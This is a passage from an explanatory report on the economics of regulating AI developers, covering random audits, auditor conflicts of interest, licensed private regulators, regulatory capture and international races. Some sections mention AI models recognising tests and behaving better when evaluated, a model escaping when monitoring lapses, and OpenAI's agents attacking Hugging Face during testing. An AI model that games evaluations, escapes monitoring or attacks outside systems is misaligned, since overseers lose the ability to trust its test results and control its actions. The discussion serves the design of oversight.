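Audits also cost money, so a regulator might check only some releases, chosen at random. Suppose an audit costs $20m and always finds a skipped precaution. Auditing one release in ten saves $180m compared with auditing all ten, and deters equally well if the penalty is ten times as large. But a developer can't pay more than it owns. If the most it could pay is $5bn, the chance of an audit has to be above 17.5% to deter it. Developers must also be unable to predict which releases the regulator will choose, or they will take care only with those.

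Auditors can use random checks within a company too. If a developer ran 1,000 tests in a year and left its monitoring software off in 50 of them, an auditor who examined 50 tests at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of those lapses. If the software was off in only one test, the chance would be 5%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch frequent lapses but will usually miss a single one, which may be enough for a model to escape.

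### What an auditor can see

An audit deters only the carelessness it can reveal. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this limit using the example of a lender that builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. The regulator suspects that some lenders understate the risk to lend more, but doesn't know which ones. It sees only a simplified description of each model, such as a formula with a few variables that approximates one with hundreds. The penalty for failing the audit is unlimited.

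Even an unlimited penalty cannot deter distortions that the simplified picture leaves out, because the regulator has no chance of discovering them. The regulator could allow only models simple enough to understand completely, but these predict less well. Blattner and colleagues find that banning more complex models is inefficient as long as the distortion is small compared with the uncertainty about future conditions.

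They also find that asking for a summary of the model's average behavior is generally inefficient, because it uses up the auditor's limited information on things both sides agree on. It is better to examine the places where the lender has a motive to distort the model. If the lender wants to distort only one feature, and the audit can measure that feature, the result can be the first best.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that gives dangerous answers to one question in 10,000, all of them about pathogens. An auditor who asked 1,000 ordinary questions would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, while one who asked only about pathogens could find the problem quickly. But the auditor has to know what to suspect. Bank regulators already know that lenders may take excessive risks or discriminate, but advanced AI may pose some dangers that nobody has thought of.

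Regulators could judge companies on results instead of inspecting their models. Blattner and colleagues show that this can make honest companies too cautious. For example, a lender that fails its audit whenever defaults are high might reject good borrowers in case a recession comes.

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that software is easier to regulate this way than people who make each decision at their own discretion, because a finished model exists before anyone uses it. A regulator can inspect the model then, which helps to tell bad decisions from bad luck and can prevent the harm. Inspection may cost more than counting bad results afterwards, so regulators could also examine the model only if something goes wrong. For catastrophic risks, waiting gives up the main benefit, which is preventing the harm. Even an inspection before release would have come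 too late for Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during testing.

### Models that recognise tests

A certificate based on tests is worth less if the model can tell when somebody is testing it. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might behave differently when tested even if its developer never intended it to.

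In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of tests and records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. That model is now well behind the most capable ones. The study shows that models can recognise tests, which they must do to behave differently in them, but it doesn't show that they behave differently.

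Suppose a certifier initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 50%. A safe model always passes the test and a dangerous one fails 90% of the time, so a pass lowers the estimate to about 9%. If half of all dangerous models recognise that they are being tested and behave well, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 35%.

Audits of the developer's conduct, such as whether it guards its model weights or runs its monitoring software, don't depend on how the model behaves under test. Certifiers can also compare test results with records of the model in ordinary use, though a model that causes harm only when a rare opportunity arises might look safe in both.

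### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the developer it assesses has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $10m a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for ten years. A critical report would put $100m of business at risk. If a lenient report has only a 1% chance of being discovered, honesty is in the auditor's financial interest only if discovery would cost it more than $10bn, far more than a small testing organisation is likely to own. If officials repeated one audit in five and always detected leniency when they did, the loss would only have to exceed $500m.

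Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when auditors depend on the companies they judge. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and an issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Both the payment arrangement and poor models of the housing market contributed to this failure, and the agencies' need to protect their reputations didn't prevent it. An AI certifier's reputation might be an even weaker safeguard, because mortgages default often enough to expose bad ratings within a few years, while a dangerous AI model may cause no disaster for much longer.

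There is better evidence on how to reduce the conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

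METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on a California state senator's website. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This shows that an investigator may need a developer's money and technology to do the work at all, which gives the developer some influence over who investigates. The free credits are not evidence of leniency, because the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

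### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the 2019 OpenAI paper about competition and safety, and Jack Clark of Anthropic would make private oversight compulsory. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under the system that Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, now propose:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
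2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules for competition between them.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets companies decide questions that voters should settle, such as how much risk to accept in return for new products. In their system, elected governments choose the goals and private regulators compete to find cheap ways of meeting them. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems perform. The earlier version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that people who build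 AI could bring these regulators knowledge that now stays inside AI developers.

Competition between regulators could also reward leniency. A developer that can switch regulators will prefer one that approves its products quickly, just as bond issuers preferred agencies that gave high ratings. The government is supposed to prevent this by auditing regulators and revoking the licences of those that miss their targets. That should work for frequent harms such as fraud or car accidents, because officials can count them.

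Judging private regulators by outcomes is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of disaster at 0.5% per release, while a lenient one allows 1%. Each oversees 50 releases over ten years. The strict regulator has a 78% chance of seeing no disaster, and the lenient one has a 61% chance. Each will probably have a perfect record, so the government can't tell them apart by outcomes. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires technical skill it lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach won't suit every case. Clark's employer would also be among the companies choosing a regulator.

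### Letting developers choose between rules

Auditors try to uncover what developers know. A regulator can also offer a choice of rules and learn from what each developer picks. David Baron and Roger Myerson developed this approach in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982). A monopolist knows its own costs but has a reason to exaggerate them when the regulator asks, to get a higher price. Baron and Myerson showed how to offer combinations of prices and subsidies so that the company does best by choosing the one meant for its true costs.

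The Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied the approach to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI* in March 2026. He argued that regulators often can't see a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that developers take advantage of this. He also said that some companies he works with, which he didn't name, had dropped software that made better hiring decisions than people did, because the legal risk was too high. The example shows how one rule for everybody can discourage good products as well as bad ones.

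Suppose there are two types of developer, and only the developer knows which type it is. A release by the safe type has a 0.1% chance of causing $500bn of harm, and a release by the risky type has a 1% chance. Leave aside the $1bn precaution, and suppose instead that close supervision by experts would remove four fifths of either risk. The regulator offers two options:

- **Light supervision, heavy liability:** supervision costs the developer $0.1bn, and it pays for all the harm it causes.
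- **Close supervision, no liability:** supervision costs the developer $2bn, and it pays no damages.

Write k and K for the costs of light and close supervision, and q_safe and q_risky for the two chances of disaster. Neither type gains by imitating the other if

k + q_safe × H ≤ K ≤ k + q_risky × H

The left-hand sum is $0.6bn and the right-hand sum is $5.1bn, so a K of $2bn satisfies both conditions. The safe developer chooses heavy liability and the risky one chooses close supervision. These choices are also best for society. Close supervision reduces expected harm by $4bn for the risky developer but by only $0.4bn for the safe one.

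But if both developers could really pay $500bn, the regulator wouldn't need the menu. It could make everyone liable and offer supervision as a service. The risky developer would buy it for $2bn because it would save $4bn in damages.

The menu becomes more useful, but also harder to design, when developers have limited assets. If each has $100bn, the risky developer expects light supervision with heavy liability to cost it only $1.1bn, made up of $1bn in damages and $0.1bn for supervision. Close supervision would cost it $2bn, so it imitates the safe developer and chooses the light option. The regulator can prevent this by charging a fee of between $0.9bn and $1.8bn for the light option. With a fee of $1.2bn, that option costs the safe developer $1.4bn and the risky one $2.3bn, so the safe developer still chooses it and the risky one chooses close supervision. Liability alone couldn't get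 the risky developer to choose close supervision, which would save it only $0.8bn in damages.

The fee would lead a safe developer that expected to earn $1bn to cancel its release, even though the release would cost society only $0.6bn. The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model also has to accept some inefficiency in return for the information.

The width of the workable fee range equals the difference between the two risks multiplied by the developer's assets, or 0.9% of those assets. If each developer has only $10bn, the fee must lie between $1.8bn and $1.89bn, so a small mistake by the regulator would lead both types to choose the same option. The menu therefore works worst for small companies, which liability also deters least.

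The menu can also fail if developers don't know their own risk. A developer whose true risk is 1% but who sincerely believes it is 0.1% will choose light supervision, even if it could pay for all the harm. The menu sorts developers by what they believe about their risk, so among dangerous developers, it gives the lightest supervision to those most confident that they are safe. Requiring independent tests before developers choose would help, as long as the tests could reveal the risk.

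The regulator must also keep its word. A developer that chooses close supervision reveals that it is risky, and officials might then be tempted to ban its product. If developers expect a ban, they won't choose close supervision. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, point out that Baron and Myerson assume the regulator can commit to its rules and transfer money to or from the company. Callander and Li's model makes neither assumption.

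### Competition and what regulators can learn

Callander and Li consider a regulator that must approve or reject a new technology after hearing from the companies that would sell it. The companies know how good their products would be, but the regulator can't verify what they say. One company dominates the existing market. If the regulator approves the technology, the company with the best new product takes the whole market.

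A newcomer with the best product recommends approval even if the technology is harmful, so the regulator learns nothing useful from its recommendation. The established company would lose its present income if a rival won the new market, so it recommends approval only if it would win that market itself and earn more than it does now. Its recommendation to approve is therefore credible, but it will favor the old technology if a rival would win.

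Each company is equally likely to have the best product, so the established company wins half the time against one rival and a tenth of the time against nine. With more competition, the regulator gets fewer credible recommendations. If the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero as the number of companies grows.

This result concerns the danger of rejecting good technologies rather than releasing unsafe ones. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the 1930s, which RCA, the dominant broadcaster, delayed by telling regulators that it would interfere with other signals. They suggest remedies such as delaying competition or letting the established company buy a rival with a better product. Either would make the established company more willing to support good innovations, but would also protect its market power.

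The model covers only claims nobody can check, so it doesn't apply where companies can offer hard evidence. Audits are valuable because they can give a regulator reason to believe a newcomer's promise. A newcomer with a safe product could then win approval without help from the dominant company.

### Laws and promises in 2026

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the reporting laws in California and New York, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares this requirement with the European Union's audit rules for online platforms. In September, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The table draws on the Illinois Senate's text of SB 315, the final law reproduced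 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers must hire an auditor every year | The state designates expert auditors, whom developers may hire | Auditors must register before doing certain AI audits |
| Timing | Audits begin in 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration required from January 2029 |
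| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | Pay at market rates, which can't depend on the result | No interests likely to impair objectivity, and no seeking a job with the client during the audit |
| Main sanction | Fines for developers | Loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and met the law's other publishing and reporting duties. If the developer hasn't committed to the $1bn precaution in its framework, skipping it isn't a violation, so the audit gives the developer no reason to take it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, and this could reveal weaknesses even when the developer has technically complied.

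Under the Senate's text, auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Developers can protect secrets by making auditors work on site and restricting notes and copies. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Because the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year, an auditor can still lose future business by being strict. The rule against paying by result therefore leaves part of the credit-rating problem in place.

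SB 813 no longer offers certified developers the protection from lawsuits that its first version included. A court may consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The change avoids giving developers immunity for meeting a weak standard, but it also gives them less reason to hire an auditor. California can withdraw an auditor's designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security.

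Some developers have promised closer checks than these laws require. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see internal models and daily conduct that a yearly audit would miss. Their effect on incentives will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can report problems to officials without the company's permission.

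The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so it imposes no fine and blocks no release if an auditor finds that a developer skipped a precaution. Any penalty would have to come from customers, investors, courts or separate laws.

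## Whether governments can apply these remedies

Developers may have reasons to take too little precaution, but that alone doesn't justify government intervention. Governments can also make things worse, which economists call government failure. Intervention is therefore justified only if the rule does less harm than the problem it is meant to correct.

In the running example, the $1bn precaution prevents $2.5bn of expected harm. Suppose a law requires it, but there is a 40% chance that officials specify it badly, in which case developers spend the $1bn and prevent no harm. The expected benefit falls to $1.5bn and the net gain to $0.5bn. If enforcement and needless delays cost more than that, society would be better off without the law.

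Critics doubt that governments can apply these remedies because companies may shape the rules for their own benefit, officials may know too little to write good rules, and the harm extends beyond the countries where the rules apply.

### Rules that suit the companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it protects them from competition. A few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule while each customer loses a little, so the companies lobby harder. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians also need consumers' votes, so an industry seldom gets everything it wants. Guerreiro and colleagues call regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, a significant risk for AI.

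A rule that costs every company the same amount can exclude smaller rivals. If compliance costs $50m a year, it takes 0.25% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20bn and half the revenue of one that earns $100m. Licensing carries the greatest risk of excluding rivals, because officials decide who may compete. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft among those who called for licences in 2023. Strict liability or a tax on expected harm is less likely to exclude small developers, because one with a safe product would pay little.

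The recent state laws don't fit Stigler's account very well. The $500m revenue threshold in California and New York spares newcomers from most of the duties. Large developers also disagreed about California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and OpenAI at first opposed. Still, OpenAI's opposition doesn't rule out capture, because a company may fight a state law in the hope of getting a weaker national one.

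Industry support for a law doesn't prove capture either. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies may back common rules because such rules ease the pressure to cut safety. In the earlier example, a precaution that cost $1bn also lost the developer $2bn of business if its rivals didn't take it. A developer that valued the added safety at $1.5bn would refuse to pay $3bn alone but would support a law that cost every developer $1bn. A developer that hoped to drive out small rivals might support the same law. A law's content is better evidence of capture than its list of supporters, especially if the law burdens small companies more than the danger of their products warrants.

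Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the same idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. Lobbying may have led New York to cut its maximum fines by 90%, though the amendment alone doesn't show who influenced it.

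A rule that drives some competitors out of the market could still make AI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some versions of their racing model, because fewer companies then compete on speed. But customers might pay higher prices, and the surviving companies would have more influence over the next set of rules.

### Rules that miss the harm

Guha and colleagues ask whether obeying any proposed rule would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone could obey it. The table summarises the difficulties they find with four common proposals.

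| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for government | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Officials need the skill to check it | Large burdens on some companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the danger | Large numbers of entries, and evasion | Less independent testing |
| Licensing | One standard has to suit many uses | Supervising the licence-holders | Protection for established companies |
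| Auditing | Experts lack agreed criteria | Keeping auditors independent | High cost |

Guha and colleagues call a rule that doesn't fit its target a "regulatory mismatch", and their main example concerns biological weapons. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and explained how to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

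Restricting chatbots removes only the risk that chatbots add. If they raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 1.1%, even a perfect ban would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, and controls on laboratories and suppliers might lower it more. But the comparison used an early version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Someone would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

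Guha and colleagues also compare the fears about AI with the fears in 2010 about home-made pathogens, which did not come true. The comparison is only weakly reassuring, because a period without a disaster is little evidence about the risk of rare ones.

Rules can also conflict. Methods that protect people's privacy can make discrimination harder to reduce, and requiring a system to explain its decisions may make it less accurate. A law that demands all four goals at once leaves officials or companies to decide which to sacrifice.

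In a preprint of their article, Guha and colleagues wrote that no American agency was well placed to audit AI. The European Union has since given its AI Office the power to evaluate models. President Trump has signed an executive order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction to an essay by Ferguson in The Free Press. Companies can refuse the request, and 30 days of access helps only if the reviewers know what to look for.

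The preprint itself recommends reports of harmful incidents and government oversight of private auditors, though it advises against a new "super-agency" for AI. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted versions of these two measures. The objection therefore applies more to badly aimed rules than to regulation in general.

### The argument for waiting

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to law, recommends that governments hold back, enforcing existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while officials gather evidence about AI. It calls this approach "strategic forbearance".

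The argument relies on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a class of AI systems is dangerous, and a year of observation would settle the question. A rule would cost companies $3bn that they could never recover. Write w for the chance that the rule proves necessary, R for its unrecoverable cost and L for the harm it would prevent during the year if the systems are dangerous. The regulator should wait if

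(1 − w) × R > w × L

The left-hand side is $2.4bn, the expected saving from not imposing a useless rule. If L is $2bn, waiting costs an expected $0.4bn, so the regulator should wait. If dangerous systems carry a 10% chance of a $500bn disaster during the year, L is $50bn. Waiting then costs an expected $10bn, so the regulator should act at once. The two sides are equal when L is $12bn.

Irreversible harm therefore weakens the case for waiting, but the option-value reasoning still applies. The calculation also assumes that the regulator learns something during the year. It may not if disasters are rare, so officials who want to learn from waiting would have to require tests in the meantime.

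ICLE replies that rules can be irreversible too, because they can shape an industry long after they become obsolete. It recommends expiry dates and regular reviews, which would lower R. But a rule with an expiry date also addresses ICLE's objection, since the regulator can act early and still correct a mistake.

ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Congress barred federal officials from setting safety rules for the design of passenger spacecraft until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits the policy with helping to build a successful industry.

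The same Act let officials continue to license launches and enforce safety standards for people on the ground. Congress held back on regulating risks to passengers, who had agreed to them. The precedent thus supports delaying rules on harm to informed customers, but offers little reason to delay rules on externalities.

Option value also applies to deploying AI. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard theory predicts delay in deploying such an uncertain technology, yet the United States and China are speeding up. In July 2026, more than 200 people, over half of them economists, signed a letter calling for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). The signatories include more than a dozen Nobel laureates, so ICLE's caution is not the consensus among economists.

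### Why each country may regulate too little

A country that regulates its developers pays most of the cost, while people elsewhere get much of the protection. Suppose countries A and B each host one developer and must decide whether to require the $1bn precaution. Each precaution prevents $2.5bn of expected harm, half of it in each country. A country that regulates alone also loses $0.5bn of business to the other. The table shows each country's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

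| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | A +1.5, B +1.5 | A −0.25, B +1.75 |
| A does not | A +1.75, B −0.25 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A is $0.25bn better off if it doesn't regulate. B is in the same position, so neither regulates, and each gives up $1.5bn.

If no business moved, both countries would regulate, because the precaution would cost each $1bn and save its own residents $1.25bn. But if five equal countries shared the harm, each country's precaution would save its own residents only $0.5bn, so none would regulate even if no business moved.

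The problem is easier to solve if one country's precaution achieves little alone. For example, criminals who want help with a weapon can use whichever country's model lacks safeguards. Suppose a single precaution prevents only $1bn of harm, while two together prevent $5bn. If B regulates, A now gains $1.5bn by regulating too and only $1bn by not regulating. If B doesn't, A loses $1bn by regulating alone. Each country will therefore cooperate if it trusts the other to. An essay in Fortune (2026) calls competition between countries over AI a "stag hunt" of this kind, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together.

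Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Lian and Schaab (2026) on AI regulation under international competition, which shows how countries' responses to one another shape their incentives to regulate. They also cite *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), which models competing firms that choose when to deploy a risky AI system. The advantage of being first can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. The model doesn't include governments, but if the same holds between countries, some would rush while others would wait to learn from their neighbours' experience.

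Regulation can also harm outsiders by being too strict. ICLE points out that developers can't feasibly train a separate model for each American state, so one state's rule about training becomes a rule for all. That state's lawmakers have little reason to consider the harm to customers elsewhere. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models. Without national safety rules to replace them, this would spare customers in other states the effects of overly strict laws but leave developers freer to impose safety risks on the public.

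### Whether developers would move

Developers might move to avoid a strict rule, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with little oversight. However, the paper calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth.

A government can make moving pointless by applying its rules to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. This works only if the market is valuable enough. In the running example, the developer gains $0.875bn by skipping the precaution. If it expects to earn $6bn worldwide, it would rather leave a country that accounts for 10% of that, and lose $0.6bn, than comply. It would comply if the country accounted for 20%, because it would then lose $1.2bn by leaving. Small countries would therefore have to act together. Controlling market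 access also doesn't help a government enforce its rules on models that a developer uses only internally, or on weights that anyone can download.

Common rules would reduce arbitrage. They would also reduce duplicated paperwork, and ProMarket suggests that companies may support them for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that coordination also has drawbacks, including slow negotiations and fewer chances to try different rules and compare the results.

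### The United States and China

Whether two rival powers could agree to hold back depends on what they expect to gain by winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. The model produces four situations:

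- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe too much to race.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the stag hunt.
- The leader pauses, and the weaker state races to overtake it.

A pause becomes more likely as the harm from a catastrophe rises and as the winner's advantage shrinks. If a catastrophe is seven times as bad as a safe victory is good, a 15% risk of catastrophe outweighs the full benefit of a safe victory. But a state that pauses alone removes only part of the risk, so it matters whether each state trusts the other to pause too. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing public and expert concern makes a pause more plausible, though they accept that the scope for one currently looks limited. Governments may not share the public's concern, and the model leaves out the problem of verifying that the other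 side has stopped.

People disagree sharply about how much a country gains by winning the AI race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that America and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use AI for repression and to shift the balance of power. Anthropic competes in this race, so it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion. An essay published by Lawfare argues that the competition has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward. Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* adds that racing is especially dangerous if China can eventually copy or steal every American breakthrough. If these critics are right, a country gives up less by regulating before its rivals do.

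In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Neither measure limits what developers may build. If the countries are in a stag hunt, regular contact could help by giving each more reason to believe the other will cooperate. If their payoffs look like those in the table, talking won't be enough, because each would gain by breaking its word. They would also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than the $0.25bn gain from it. Meanwhile, trade policy may be reducing trust between them. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, finds that policies meant to dominate AI tend to help the countries that already have the largest technology companies, and considers them a poor way to build trust.
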